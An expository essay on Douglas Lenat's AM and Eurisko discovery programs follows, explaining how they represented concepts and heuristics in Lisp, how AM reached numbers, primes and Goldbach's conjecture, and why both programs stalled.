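# Why AM and Eurisko Succeeded and Then Stalled: Representation, Lisp and the Evidence for Self-Improving Programs

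## How AM and Eurisko worked, and what has to be explained

AM and Eurisko are computer programs that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and early 1980s to study how discovery works. Each started with a stock of ideas and rules of thumb, and used the rules to add to the ideas without being given a problem to solve. AM, which Lenat finished at Stanford in 1976, started from elementary set theory and reached the natural numbers, multiplication, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, the still unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Eurisko, which he began that year, could also alter its own rules of thumb. Both programs stalled after producing their best-known results.

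AM outputs definitions, examples of the things defined, and conjectures that hold for the examples it has tried, but it proves nothing. Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), reproduces two main records of the program at work: an excerpt covering the discovery of primes, and a log of 256 tasks from what he thought was perhaps its best run. He tidied the wording of the printout and cut tasks he considered tangential from the excerpt. The two records number their tasks differently, so figures for the same discovery do not always match.

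### Lists, CAR and CDR

Lenat wrote both programs in Lisp, a programming language that keeps its data in lists. A list is a row of items between parentheses, such as (A B C). An item can be an atom, meaning a single symbol like A, or another list, so ((A B) C) is a list of two items. The function CAR returns the first item of a list and CDR returns the rest. For example, given (A B C), CAR returns A and CDR returns (B C).

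A predicate is a function that answers true or false. In Lisp, T means true, and NIL means both false and the empty list. A Lisp function usually works through a list of any length by recursion, which means it processes the CAR and then calls itself on the CDR until nothing remains. Lisp functions are themselves lists, so a program can open a function's definition, delete a piece, and run what is left, as AM does.

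AM works with three structures besides the list. A set has no order and no repeated items. An ordered set ("oset") has order but no repeats. A bag allows repeats and ignores order, so (A A B) and (A B A) are the same bag. Bags matter most here, because AM's numbers are bags.

### The parts of AM

Lenat gave AM 115 starting concepts. A concept is a data structure with about 25 named slots, which the thesis calls facets, such as Definitions, Examples, Generalizations, Conjectures and Worth. The Definitions slot holds a predicate that Lisp can run, so AM can test whether any object is an example of the concept. In the concept for prime numbers that AM eventually built, the Examples slot contains 2, 3, 5, 7 and a few more, a slot for failures contains the number 12, and Worth is 800 on a scale of 0 to 1000.

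The starting concepts cover structures (sets, lists, bags), equality, and 47 operations such as union, insertion, deletion, and function composition. Lenat aimed for the concepts a child of about four might have, borrowing the psychologist Jean Piaget's idea of prenumerical thought. He left out numbers and proof. On average he filled in about eight slots per concept, and all AM does is fill in or check the other slots, creating new concepts along the way.

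AM's rules of thumb are called heuristics. Lenat speaks of 250 and lists 242 in an appendix; a later count gives 243. Each heuristic has an if-part, a series of quick tests that Lisp can run, and a then-part, which can only add a task to the agenda, create a concept, or change an entry in a slot. One heuristic reads, roughly, "if some but not most examples of X are also examples of Y, create the concept of things that are both." Lenat attached each rule to the concept it concerns, and most of them ended up on very general concepts. The concept Any-concept has 121 rules, while the concept of inserting an item into a set has none. To find rules for a task, AM starts at the concept in question and climbs through its generalizations. On average, it climbs about four steps and finds about 35 rules of the kind it needs.

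Lenat (1976) describes collecting these rules by working backwards from primes in *Discovery in Mathematics as Heuristic Search*, the talk for his oral examination. Someone who knows about divisors can reach primes by looking at extreme cases, here numbers with very few divisors. Someone who knows multiplication can reach divisors by looking at its inverse. Multiplication comes from repeating addition, and so on down to inserting an item in a set. Applied forwards, the same rules should rediscover the concepts Lenat started from. A sceptic will object that the rules therefore contain the route. In the thesis, Lenat replies that he thought it unfair to include any rule that could guide AM in only one situation, and he points out that the line of rules that led AM to factor numbers also led it to split them into sums.

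### One turn of the loop

AM keeps its tasks on a list called the agenda. Each task specifies an action, a slot and a concept, for example "fill in examples of Primes", and includes the reasons attached by the heuristics that proposed it. AM repeatedly takes the task with the highest priority and carries it out, which Lenat calls the whole control structure. Choosing the task is difficult because, with a couple of hundred concepts and perhaps twenty blank slots in each, about 4,000 tasks are possible at any moment. Lenat guessed that an observer would typically find about six of them reasonable.

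The reasons are English sentences, but AM cannot read them. It can only check whether two of them are identical. What counts is the rating, from 0 to 1000, that the proposing heuristic attaches to each. AM combines the ratings R with the worths of the action, the slot and the concept:

priority = √(ΣR²)/1000 × (0.2 × action + 0.3 × slot + 0.5 × concept)

The square-root term cannot exceed 1. *AM* (1979), a later version of the thesis chapter on heuristics, works through the task "check examples of Primes". Four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500 give a square-root term of 0.648. Worths of 100 for checking, 700 for the Examples slot and 800 for Primes give the other factor, 630. The priority is 0.648 × 630, or 408. AM also uses the priority to set the task's budget, dividing it by ten to get the seconds of computer time it may spend (about 41) and by two to get the list cells of memory it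 may use (about 204).

When the top task is to fill in examples of Equal, the predicate that tests whether two lists are identical, AM gathers the relevant heuristics. Following one of them, it picks pairs of lists at random and runs Equal on each. In the illustration in *AM*, the program tries 244 pairs and finds 2 that are equal, which it stores as examples. Another heuristic now applies because Equal is a predicate, AM has spent at least ten seconds trying random cases, and the ratio of successes to failures is above zero but below 0.05. Its then-part adds the task "fill in generalizations of Equal" to the agenda, with the reason that a less restrictive concept might be more interesting. The rule rates this reason at three times the ratio of failures to successes, 3 × 242/2 = 363. Lenat wrote each of these rating formulas by hand. AM then returns to the agenda.

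### From equal lists to numbers

In the log of the best run, the first forty tasks do mostly routine work, collecting examples of sets, bags, unions and insertions. At task 41 AM tries to find examples of Equal and gets 151 failures and 2 successes. Task 42 is to generalize it. Lenat had supplied a recursive definition, which in plain words runs as follows:

```
EQUAL(x, y)
  two atoms:            true if they are the same atom
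  an atom and a list:   false
  two empty lists:      true
  only one list empty:  false
  otherwise:            EQUAL(CAR x, CAR y) and EQUAL(CDR x, CDR y)
```

A heuristic suggests weakening the last line by deleting one of its two halves, provided that the function still calls itself. AM makes each deletion separately. If it drops the CAR half, the new function goes through two lists in step and returns true if they end at the same time. It treats (A B C) and (X Y Z) as equal because it no longer compares their items. AM had the definition and some examples, but it was the person at the terminal, whom Lenat calls the user, who saw that the function compares lengths and renamed it Same-size.

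Without the CDR half, the function compares how many opening parentheses two lists begin with and the first atom after them. The computer scientist Donald Knuth, who sat on Lenat's committee, remarked that this too could serve as a basis for numbers. AM never reached numbers this way. Nearly all the lists it had were only one level deep, and on those the function did little more than compare first items.

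Task 44 applies an operation called CANONIZE, one of the 115 starting concepts. CANONIZE takes two predicates, a loose one P1 and a strict one P2, and tries to build a function f that puts things into a standard form, such that

P1(x, y) is true exactly when P2(f(x), f(y)) is true.

Here the loose predicate is Same-size and the strict one is Equal, so f must turn any two lists of the same length into identical lists. AM first converts an argument of Same-size from a list to a set or a bag and finds that the answer does not change, so f can use a single type. Shuffling the items does not change the answer either, which leaves bag or set. Varying the repeated items does change it, so the type must be a bag. To decide what to do with the items themselves, CANONIZE uses a comment that the earlier heuristic left in the new definition when it cut out the CAR half of Equal. The comment records that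 the function ignores the CARs, so CANONIZE replaces every item with the same symbol, T. The finished f therefore converts a structure to a bag and turns each item into T. Both (A B C) and (X Y Z) become (T T T).

AM recorded the set of such standard forms, bags of Ts, as a new concept. The user renamed the concept Numbers and the function f Size. Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs at MIT, attributes the naming to Lenat in *Discovery Systems* (1987) and thinks it mattered. On his reading, AM had made one token for each size, and Lenat linked the token (T T T) to the class of all structures with three members when he chose the word. That seems right about what AM represented, but a bag of Ts is a unary numeral whatever anyone calls it, and AM's later operations on the bags amount to arithmetic even without the name. AM never used CANONIZE again, and people who later attempted to rebuild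 the program tried to explain why.

However, the names the user chose did have some effect. In the log, one of AM's reasons for choosing task 44, the most important step in the run, is that the user had just renamed Same-size. The renaming counted towards the task's priority, but it may not have been decisive, because a heuristic had proposed the task anyway and there were several other reasons for it.

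### Arithmetic, primes and Goldbach's conjecture

Once AM has the concept Numbers, a heuristic leads it to try restricting old operations to numbers. Bag-union combines two bags, so (T T T) and (T T) give (T T T T T). AM tests whether combining two numbers always gives a number, finds that it does in every case it tries, and records the result. Other operations follow in the same way, and the user names them.

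| What AM built | Name the user gave it |
|---|---|
| Bag-union, restricted to bags of Ts | Add2 (addition) |
| Bag-intersection, restricted to bags of Ts | Minimum |
| Bag-difference, restricted to bags of Ts | Subtract |
| Pairs of numbers whose difference is the empty bag | LEQ ("less than or equal to") |
| For each item in one bag, a copy of a second bag, all joined together | TIMES |
| Addition with the same number in both places | Doubling |
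| Multiplication with the same number in both places | Squaring |

Around this point Lenat also switched on a function that printed each bag of Ts as a decimal number, so from then on the trace shows 12 where AM held twelve Ts.

AM had built (x+y)+z and x+(y+z) as separate operations. It found no case in which they differed, so it merged them, and addition could then take a whole bag of numbers at once. The same happened with multiplication. A heuristic then proposed the inverse of multiplication. The result was factorization, a function that takes a number and returns every bag of numbers greater than 1 with that product. For 12 the bags are (12), (2 6), (3 4) and (2 2 3). AM reached multiplication by four different routes, and each coincidence raised the concept's worth.

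AM obtained the divisors of a number by combining the inverse of multiplication with a kind of union. Lenat writes that AM received no help from the user in the best run, but in his log the user goes beyond naming things and supplies algorithms for square roots, inverse multiplication and divisors. AM already had a slow but working definition in each case, so the algorithms only made it faster. The speed still mattered because AM abandoned a task when its time ran out.

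AM found primes through its heuristic about extreme cases. In the excerpt, AM sorts numbers by how many divisors they have. It finds none with no divisors, one with a single divisor, 24 with two, and 11 with three. (AM's own definitions used sets with no member, one member and so on, and Lenat put in the numerals for the reader.) To look for a pattern in the last group, AM picks one member, 49, and checks which other concepts it is an example of. It is an odd number and a perfect square. The other ten are all perfect squares, but not all odd. AM therefore takes the square roots of the numbers with three divisors and finds that each root has exactly two divisors. It raises the worth of "numbers with 2 divisors" from 100 to 600. The user then tells AM to call these numbers Primes.

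Next AM looks for patterns in the factorizations of 12 and proposes 13 conjectures, two of which survive a test on 26 known examples. One is that every number has a factorization made up only of primes. AM makes prime factorization a concept, examines it, and finds that no number it has tried has more than one. The boundary cases 0 and 1 fail, so AM limits the claim to numbers above 1. The user names it the unique factorization conjecture, which mathematicians know as the fundamental theorem of arithmetic. AM had 17 examples supporting it.

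AM reaches Goldbach's conjecture by a parallel route, through addition. It lists the ways of writing a number as a sum, looks for numbers that are sums of two primes, and finds 18 examples, the printed ones all at or below 18. Apart from the smallest cases, every even number is among them. AM tests the exceptions and amends the claim to all even numbers above 2, printing a warning that the conjecture will be "cute but useless". The warning came from a note that a heuristic had attached to Primes when AM created the concept. According to the note, conjectures linking primes to multiplication or division would be natural and useful. Goldbach's conjecture involves addition, so it did not qualify. The user supplied Goldbach's name.

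The division of labour is fairly clear at most steps. AM carried out the edits, tests and restrictions, and kept or dropped the results by worth scores that it computed from Lenat's formulas. The user recognized which results were famous. Someone who did not know number theory would have seen a long list of definitions that included the primes.

That list was mixed in quality. Lenat reports that the 115 concepts grew to about 300, and estimates that the new ones included 25 winners, 100 acceptable concepts and 60 losers. Elsewhere in the thesis he gives about 200 new concepts, 130 of them acceptable, some two dozen of those significant, and 60 or 70 "real losers". By either count, roughly one in eight new concepts was a winner and about two in three were at least acceptable. Lenat made all these judgements himself. The losers include an operation that tests whether two things are equal and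 inserts the word "False" or "True" into a third, and the composition of composition with itself, several layers deep. In the thesis abstract, Lenat writes that AM rediscovered "hundreds of common concepts", which is hard to reconcile with 25 winners. Two ideas were new to him. One concerned numbers with unusually many divisors, which he later learned the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined in 1915.

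### Eurisko

Lenat designed Eurisko to remove a limit he had built into AM. In AM a heuristic's if-part could be almost any Lisp predicate, and *AM* concedes that this freedom made it hard for the program to inspect its own rules or synthesize new ones. Eurisko treats heuristics as concepts, each with slots, examples and a worth, like the concept of a set or a number, so it can apply heuristics to heuristics. For example, a rule for specializing whatever has mostly failed but occasionally done well can be applied to another rule or to itself. Lenat wrote Eurisko in RLL-1, a language built on Lisp in which even the kinds of slot can be changed. He started the work at Carnegie Mellon University in 1976, moved it to Stanford in 1978, and later said that nothing good came of it for the first five years. Its reported successes, in fields as different as chip design and a war game, followed in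 the early 1980s.

### Two questions

AM stalled within a single run. A typical run took about 200 tasks, one hour of processor time and two hours of real time. It ended when memory filled up, but Lenat notes that performance was already getting worse by then, and that it worsened as AM moved further from its starting concepts. AM defined exponentiation but made no discoveries about it, and it never mastered remainders or greatest common divisors, which are needed to make progress in number theory. In his thesis of July 1976, Lenat described the limit as already reached. Eurisko's stall is harder to date. Its main results were in print by 1983, and from 1984 Lenat put his effort into Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. In March 1987, Haase wrote that the promise of AM had not been borne out.

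Any account of AM and Eurisko has to explain why good results came so quickly and why they stopped. An answer to one question may not answer the other. If Lisp made the first discoveries easy, one still has to show that it made the later ones hard. If an indulgent reader supplied much of the meaning, there is less early success to explain, but that doesn't explain why the program stopped producing results worth interpreting. The literature offers six possible answers, some to one question and some to both.

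- Lenat's answer in 1976 was that the heuristics produced the discoveries, and that AM stalled because it could not make new heuristics to suit its new concepts.
- His later answer gives much of the credit to the representation, since small edits to short Lisp functions often yield elementary mathematics and seldom yield anything so useful further afield.
- Haase's answer is closure: a program keeps going only if it can feed the concepts it forms back into the process that formed them, and parts of AM could not.
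- Perhaps the starting operations, such as composing two functions or inverting one, were so dense in familiar mathematics that almost any search with them would have come upon arithmetic and then thinned out.
- The programs may have lacked knowledge, including the experience of the world outside mathematics from which people draw analogies and a sense of what is worth pursuing.
- Or the reports are unreliable, because the person at the terminal did part of the discovering and the published documents do not show how much.

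## Lenat and Brown's argument that Lisp fitted elementary mathematics

Lenat first explained AM's stall by a shortage of heuristics. AM started with rules about sets, operations and concepts in general. Once it reached numbers and divisors, it was in a new field and had no way of finding powerful rules specific to that field. Lenat calls heuristics "compiled hindsight" in *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982), and on that view a program that enters a new field has no hindsight to draw on. *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization*, a project description from April 1980, still gives the discovery of new domain-specific heuristics as the bottleneck.

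The remedy looked simple because Lenat assumed in 1976 that heuristics were a field like sets or numbers, which a program could explore with the methods AM had used on mathematics. When he applied the heuristics to each other, the results were repeatedly terrible. The first explanation did not account for why methods that had led from sets to prime numbers produced almost nothing when applied to heuristics.

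Lenat's answer was that mathematics had been an unusually easy case. He and John Seely Brown, a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, made this argument in a five-page conference paper, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983), and in a longer journal article in 1984 that also replied to critics. They write that the failed attempt to discover heuristics made AM's earlier success understandable, and they ask where the meaning of a program's concepts "really resides". Lenat's 1983 journal paper *EURISKO* works through the same argument with code and examples.

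### The argument from Lisp

Mathematicians call the kind of predicate that AM keeps in a concept's Definitions slot a characteristic function. It is true of everything that falls under the concept and false of everything else. Lenat's example is the concept SetOfSets, whose definition is two lines of Lisp:

```
(LAMBDA (S)
  (AND (APPLY* (DEFN SET) S)
       (EVERY S (DEFN SET))))
```

LAMBDA introduces a function, here with one input called S. The first line after it runs the definition of Set on S, and the next runs it on every member of S. The predicate is therefore true when S is a set and all its members are sets. To generalize the concept, AM can write List where the code has Set. The new predicate is true of lists whose members are all lists, which is a good concept. AM makes the change without checking that the result is meaningful. It treats the new code as a definition, sets up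 a concept with it, and may later look for examples and conjectures.

Lenat concludes that AM was really moving about in a space of "small Lisp predicates", and that mathematical concepts were what the predicates happened to define. His argument has four premises:

1. AM made new concepts by modifying and combining short pieces of Lisp code.
2. John McCarthy, who designed Lisp, built ties to the foundations of mathematics into it, so common mathematical functions have short Lisp definitions.
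3. A small change to a short definition often gives another short definition, and in Lisp this is often the definition of a different, useful mathematical concept.
4. Lisp has no such tie to heuristics. Rules of thumb took long stretches of Lisp to write down, and small changes to them usually gave useless rules.

Lenat and Brown concluded that AM did well because its editing operations matched the way it represented elementary mathematics, and that it stopped producing good results where the two no longer matched.

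The second premise is easy to see in small cases. Joining two predicates with AND gives a predicate for the intersection of the two sets they describe. Deleting one half of an AND gives a wider class. Mathematicians also use recursion to define lists and whole numbers. LAMBDA comes from the logician Alonzo Church's notation for functions, and Lenat credits Church alongside McCarthy. An edit that leaves a Lisp predicate able to run therefore tends to be one that a mathematician might make on purpose.

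The length of expressions matters as well. Lenat writes that "brevity is a key attribute in any kind of asemantic exploration", meaning a search that manipulates expressions without using their meanings. The number of possible expressions grows rapidly with length. With ten symbols to choose from, there are 100,000 strings of five symbols and ten billion strings of ten. These figures are only a rough guide, because most of the strings are not programs and AM changed working code instead of drawing symbols at random. But if the useful concepts are among the short expressions, a program that knows almost nothing about the space it is searching still has a fair chance of finding them.

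Lenat attributes AM's slowdown within mathematics to the growing length of its definitions. As AM built concepts out of earlier ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the old operations produced fewer useful results. He lists four things that could have helped: new editing operations, new heuristics to guide them, new slots or programming primitives that would make the definitions short again, or a human expert working with the program. Lenat thus kept his first explanation, a lack of new heuristics, but made it secondary to the match between operations and representation. Once a program has a good match, as AM did at the start, discovering new heuristics becomes the main problem.

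Lenat does not explain in *EURISKO* why AM's definitions grew longer. The definition of SetOfSets is short because it refers to Set by name instead of copying out Set's definition. A program that named every new concept and always used the name afterwards could in principle keep its definitions short however far it went. AM's definitions may have grown because of its method, since an operation that cuts pieces out of a definition has little to cut when the definition consists of names. If so, part of the problem came from how AM wrote new definitions, and it could have arisen in a language other than Lisp.

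### One definition, edited three ways

AM's discovery of numbers, which began with list equality, is the clearest case of a small edit producing a valuable result. *Traces of AM in Action* (1976), a draft appendix to Lenat's thesis, gives AM's starting definition of equality and describes the two deletions AM made in it. The code below is a compact version of that definition, with sample lists and a third edit added as illustrations.

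```
(DEFUN EQUAL (X Y)
  (COND ((AND (ATOM X) (ATOM Y)) (EQ X Y))
        ((OR (ATOM X) (ATOM Y)) NIL)
        (T (AND (EQUAL (CAR X) (CAR Y))
                (EQUAL (CDR X) (CDR Y))))))
```

COND uses the first case whose test is true, and EQ checks whether two atoms are the same. Lisp counts the empty list as an atom, so the first two cases also handle the end of a list. The last case contains the two halves that AM could delete, the CAR test and the CDR test.

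Given (A B C) and (D E F), the function compares A with D, finds different atoms, and returns false.

AM deleted the CAR test. Without it, the function calls itself on (B C) and (E F), then on (C) and (F), then on two empty lists. Two empty lists are the same atom, so the function returns true. If the second list is (D E), the function reaches (C) and the empty list, and returns false.

Deleting the CDR test instead makes the function return false for (A B C) and (D E F), because A and D differ, and true for (A B C) and (A D), because both lists begin with A.

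The third edit keeps both tests but changes the AND that joins them to OR, so the function returns true if either test succeeds. It returns true for (A B C) and (D E F) because the lists end together, even though all three comparisons of items fail. It returns true for (A B C) and (A D) because the first items match.

| Version | (A B C) and (D E F) | (A B C) and (D E) | (A B C) and (A D) | What it tests on simple lists |
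|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | false | false | false | same items in the same order |
| CAR test deleted | true | false | false | same length |
| CDR test deleted | false | false | true | same first item |
| AND changed to OR | true | false | true | same length, or the same item at some position |

All three edits are tiny, and all three versions run. Each accepts every pair that the original accepts, so each is a proper generalization of equality. But the OR version is a dead end for AM, because CANONIZE has to give two lists the same standard form exactly when the relation holds between them, and no standard form can do that here. The OR version relates (A B C) to (A D), which share their first item, and (A D) to (X Y), which have the same length. All three lists would therefore need the same standard form, but the OR version does not relate (A B C) to (X Y).

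AM's early tests might not have caught the problem. *Traces of AM in Action* reports that about 1% of random pairs passed the test for equality and about 10% passed the test for equal length. AM treated the second figure as promising because the new predicate was looser than the old one but still rejected most pairs. The OR version accepts every pair of simple lists that the length test accepts, and a few more, so it would probably have looked just as promising until CANONIZE failed.

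The same appendix shows that AM also tried loosening the non-recursive cases of this definition. This produced only trivial concepts, which either returned true for everything or did the same as the original. AM apparently did not try one useful edit to these cases, changing the NIL in the second case to T. That gives a function that, on simple lists, tests whether one list begins with the whole of the other, so (A B) and (A B C) pass.

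The recorded results for this one definition are a couple of trivial ones, one concept (same first item) that AM hardly pursued, and one (same length) that led to arithmetic. The example supports Lenat's claim that a short Lisp definition has interesting neighbours. It also shows that much depended on which neighbours AM tried and on its stock of lists, nearly all of which were only one level deep.

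### The same edit on a heuristic

Eurisko did make the AND-to-OR change, but to one of its own rules. The heuristic H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic recommended generalizing anything with such a record. H12 began with a quick check of whether it might be relevant to the current task, using several conditions joined by AND. Eurisko replaced the AND with OR. The new rule passed this check much more often but was actually relevant no more often than H12, and the check was not noticeably faster. Eurisko deleted the new rule and wrote another advising against this kind of change.

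Lenat blames the size of the rules. At first, Eurisko stored each heuristic in two main slots, IF and THEN, and many of these held more than a page of Lisp, but the editing operations worked well on pieces of about two lines. Lenat compares a large program to a structure in unstable equilibrium, with thousands of parts that depend on each other, so that a random change nearly always causes an error. In his words, "it's mathematics that's special". He later divided the rules among many small slots, and reports that the old operations then produced good heuristics again.

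However, H12 also fits a different explanation, in which length and Lisp matter less. A loosened mathematical predicate is still a concept with examples that AM can collect and compare, and it cannot be wrong. A loosened heuristic gives the same advice in more situations, including those where the advice is bad. Even a perfectly natural notation for heuristics would not remove this difference. Lenat notes that testing a rule takes about ten times more effort than testing an ordinary concept, because the program may have to create and test a dozen concepts to find out how useful the rule is. Heuristics may therefore have been harder to discover because they had to meet a higher standard and took more work to test.

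### How a falling hit rate stops a search

Lenat's "hit rate" is the share of edits that produce a new and useful item. The hit rate matters because AM builds on its own results. As Haase points out, a program that only combines the concepts it started with has a limited number of things to try. AM's 115 starting concepts make 115 × 115 = 13,225 ordered pairs for each way of combining two concepts, and a computer can try them all. To get further, the program has to use its discoveries as material for the next round.

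Suppose that a program tries 20 new items from each useful concept, that a fraction h of them are useful, and that it discards the rest. Each useful concept then leads to 20 × h useful concepts in the next round. If h is one in two, this comes to 10. If h is one in a thousand, it comes to 0.02. Starting from 115 useful concepts, the expected numbers are:

| Round | New useful concepts at one in two | New useful concepts at one in a thousand |
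|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 11,500 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 115,000 | 0.001 |

At a hit rate of one in two, the program runs out of memory while it still has concepts to explore. At one in a thousand, it tries 2,300 items in the first round, keeps about two, and probably finds nothing after that. The turning point is a hit rate h of one in twenty, where 20 × h = 1 and each concept leads to one new concept on average. A search can therefore die out at hit rates well above one in a thousand. This assumes 20 attempts per concept, and with 200 the turning point would be one in two hundred.

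More computing can partly make up for a low hit rate, though not enough to match the pace of discovery that made AM impressive. If each of the 200 or so tasks in a typical AM run tested one new item, a hit rate of one in two would give 100 useful items per run, and one in a thousand would give one useful item every five runs. When Eurisko worked on chip design, roughly one plausible device in 500 was interesting, and Lenat put more than 10,000 hours of computing into the search.

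The calculation also assumes that the program can tell good results from bad ones. If a program keeps its failures and tries to build on them too, the useful concepts get a smaller share of the attempts and the search dies out sooner. Duplicates have a similar effect. Lenat writes that Eurisko's new concepts often turned out to be equivalent to old ones. The same thing happened when AM looked for interesting kinds of set by adding a condition to the definition of Set. *Traces of AM in Action* reports three results: ordinary sets under a new definition, the empty set under a new definition, and sets with exactly one member. Only the last was a new concept.

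### What AM already had

A remark of Lenat's in *EURISKO* weakens the evidence from AM's arithmetic, the best-known result of either program. He advises builders of discovery programs to avoid well-developed fields, because people have already found a good way to represent the knowledge in them. A program for such a field will probably start with that representation, which makes discovery easier and gives its builder "misleading information" about how discovery works. He gives AM as an example, and attaches little significance to its discovery of arithmetic because it started with the bag, the natural way to represent the inputs of arithmetic functions.

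AM conjectured that every number above 1 has a single factorization into primes. The conjecture is true as AM stated it because AM represented factorizations as bags, which keep repeated elements but ignore order. The prime factors of 12 are 2, 2 and 3, and as a bag they form a single factorization that no other number shares. With sets, 12 and 6 would share the factorization {2, 3}. With lists, 12 would have three factorizations, (2 2 3), (2 3 2) and (3 2 2), so AM would have found counterexamples straight away.

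Bags were less important for the numbers themselves. A list of three Ts can represent the number three, and joining it to a list of two Ts gives a list of five, so AM could have reached addition with lists. Sets would not have worked, because a set can contain T only once and counting would stop at one.

Lisp provides lists, but Lenat himself put bags among AM's starting concepts, so some of the good fit between AM's representation and arithmetic came from his choice of concepts rather than from Lisp. He granted that heuristics that seemed obvious and general might similarly have encoded known mathematics, because mathematics has shaped people's sense of what is obvious. He strongly believed that they had not, and saw Eurisko as a good test of this.

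### Explanation or redescription

Part of the argument is close to a tautology. The claim that AM succeeded because small changes often gave useful concepts restates the fact that needs explaining, which is that AM often found useful concepts by making small changes. Lenat calls his reasoning "admittedly circular", because he drew his criteria for a suitable field from the same successes and failures that he used them to explain. He adds that only further work with Eurisko could test the criteria.

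The claims about length and about Lisp are not circular. One can measure the length of a definition without knowing whether it led anywhere, and one can write the same concepts in another language. A fair test would take AM's starting definitions, generate every result of a single edit, and ask mathematicians to rate the results without knowing where they came from. The same procedure with another representation would show how much of the fit was due to Lisp. Lenat's explanation would be in trouble if

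- a program with a quite different representation rediscovered the same mathematics just as easily,
- AM's useful concepts turned out to come mostly from operations that never touch the Lisp code,
- or AM's hit rate fell at the same pace for short definitions as for long ones.

The second of these possibilities looks like a real threat to the argument, but how serious it is depends on what counts as an edit. In its best-known run, AM edited code itself when it made the deletion that produced the test for equal length. But most of the later steps towards primes, such as restricting bag operations to numbers and inverting multiplication, do not require looking inside a function. *Traces of AM in Action* gives another example, in which AM combined inserting an item into a structure with deleting it again, and found that the two steps together never change a bag or a list but can change a set.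 (Inserting A into the set {A, B} does nothing, and deleting A then leaves {B}.) The combination therefore tests whether a structure allows repeated items, and AM could have built it in any language with functions.

Lenat counts function substitution, the elimination of arguments, and composition (using one function's result as another's input) among Lisp's basic mutators. On this broad definition, AM did work by editing Lisp, but many of the edits are ordinary mathematical operations that owe little to Lisp. On a narrow definition, where editing means changing code inside a function, the tie to Lisp matters much more but explains fewer of AM's discoveries. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, takes the narrow view and claims in *Lenat's AM program* (1987) that AM very rarely used mutation at all. The Lisp explanation is strongest for the step from equality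 to equal length, which is only one step but an important one, since the numbers came from it.

As for the hit rate, Lenat published several figures that bear on it, and each counts something different.

| Program and field | What Lenat counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AM, mathematics | new concepts that were winners | about 1 in 8 |
| AM, mathematics | new concepts that were at least acceptable | about 2 in 3 |
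| Eurisko, mathematics | concepts considered that proved interesting | 1 in 5 |
| Eurisko, chip design | plausible devices that were interesting | about 1 in 500 |

The figures for AM rest on Lenat's own judgement. In mathematics, Eurisko picked out 200 concepts as interesting from about a thousand, and a person later confirmed the 200. Lenat does not mention a similar check on the other 800. He also writes that Eurisko's record in mathematics was a bit better than AM's hit rate, but the figures he gives there are shares of running time, with about half spent on useful results and about a quarter on awful concepts.

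Lenat writes that chip design suited his methods because interesting devices were neither too rare nor too common. If one candidate in five had been interesting, he says, nobody would have needed an AI program to find them. Eurisko's rate in elementary mathematics was one in five, which by his standard suggests that an AI program was not needed there. The comparison is rough, because the two fields' candidates are different things, but it agrees with his view that elementary mathematics was an easy case.

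None of the figures separates short definitions from long ones, or one editing operation from another. Lenat, the best witness, saw AM's results get worse as its definitions grew. But AM was also running out of memory, lacking heuristics for number theory and exhausting the easiest concepts at the same time, so we cannot use his counts to separate the effects of these problems from the effect of length.

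## Eurisko's results as a test of the representation argument

Lenat believed that AM's editing operations worked poorly on heuristics because each heuristic was a long lump of Lisp. Eurisko let him test this explanation. If he was right, the same operations should work better on heuristics written in short pieces. He turned to this approach in 1979, and by 1982 he had tried Eurisko in eight fields, including the study of heuristics and the study of slots.

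### Dividing a heuristic into slots

Lenat began by looking for actions that many heuristics performed in the same way, such as printing a message just before they finished. He moved the printing code into a new slot called ThenFinallyPrint, where it could be shorter because the slot's definition covered the details that the heuristics had in common. He did the same for other kinds of test and action until no heuristic had a general IF or THEN slot. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3.

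Divided among Eurisko's slots, AM's rule about concepts that share some of their examples might look like this (the slot names are Lenat's, the contents an illustration in plain words):

```
IfPotentiallyRelevant:  X is a concept with known examples
IfTrulyRelevant:        some, but under half, of them are examples of Y
ThenDefineNewConcepts:  the things that are both X and Y
ThenFinallyPrint:       a line announcing the new concept
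```

If Eurisko changes "both X and Y" in the third slot to "X but not Y", the result is another rule that creates concepts, perhaps a good one. A similar change at a random point in a page of code could just as easily break the part that handles printing.

Each kind of slot also has its own concept, which records what may fill the slot and which concepts can have it. For example, the slot IsA lists the classes that something belongs to, and its concept gives Examples as its inverse, so when Eurisko adds an entry to one slot, it can update the other. For ThenDefineNewConcepts, the program has a record that the code will create new concepts, often by copying old ones with changes, and that this should take about ten seconds per concept. Lenat attributes the improvement to this advance knowledge. He says that edits to small, labelled pieces made sense almost every time, while edits to a large,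 unlabelled block of code almost never did, but he gives no success rate for either.

Lenat's remedy shortened the code and added information about what each part of a definition was for. AM had little of that information, though its early definitions were also short. An improvement could therefore come from either change.

Eurisko could also extend the set of slots. One rule recommended splitting any kind of slot that held three times as many entries as the average. In chip design, the Parts slot came to hold dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries, and Eurisko replaced it with separate slots for gates, doped regions and other kinds of parts. On average, it defined one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983), Lenat treats changing the representation as a separate step in discovery, rarer than inventing heuristics, and assumes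 that heuristics can guide this step as well.

### Mathematics and Lisp programming

Eurisko first worked in the same field as AM. Lenat and two other AI researchers, W. W. Bledsoe and Herbert Simon, had condensed AM's heuristics into 50, which covered most of the original 243. Eurisko started from the same concepts of set theory as AM and, unsurprisingly, repeated many of AM's results.

Eurisko took some 500 hours of running to find the 200 concepts it rated interesting, out of about a thousand. Eleven of the 200 were heuristics that Lenat found valuable, about one every 45 hours, and seven were new kinds of slot. One of the heuristics recommends looking for a fast algorithm whenever an inverse function will be used even once. Eurisko derived it from cases such as multiplication, which is quick, and its inverse, finding every factorization of a number, which is slow. The advice is sound,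 but Lenat already followed it. The user of AM had supplied a faster algorithm for inverse multiplication in 1976, and Lenat replaced Eurisko's own slow factoring method with an efficient one by hand.

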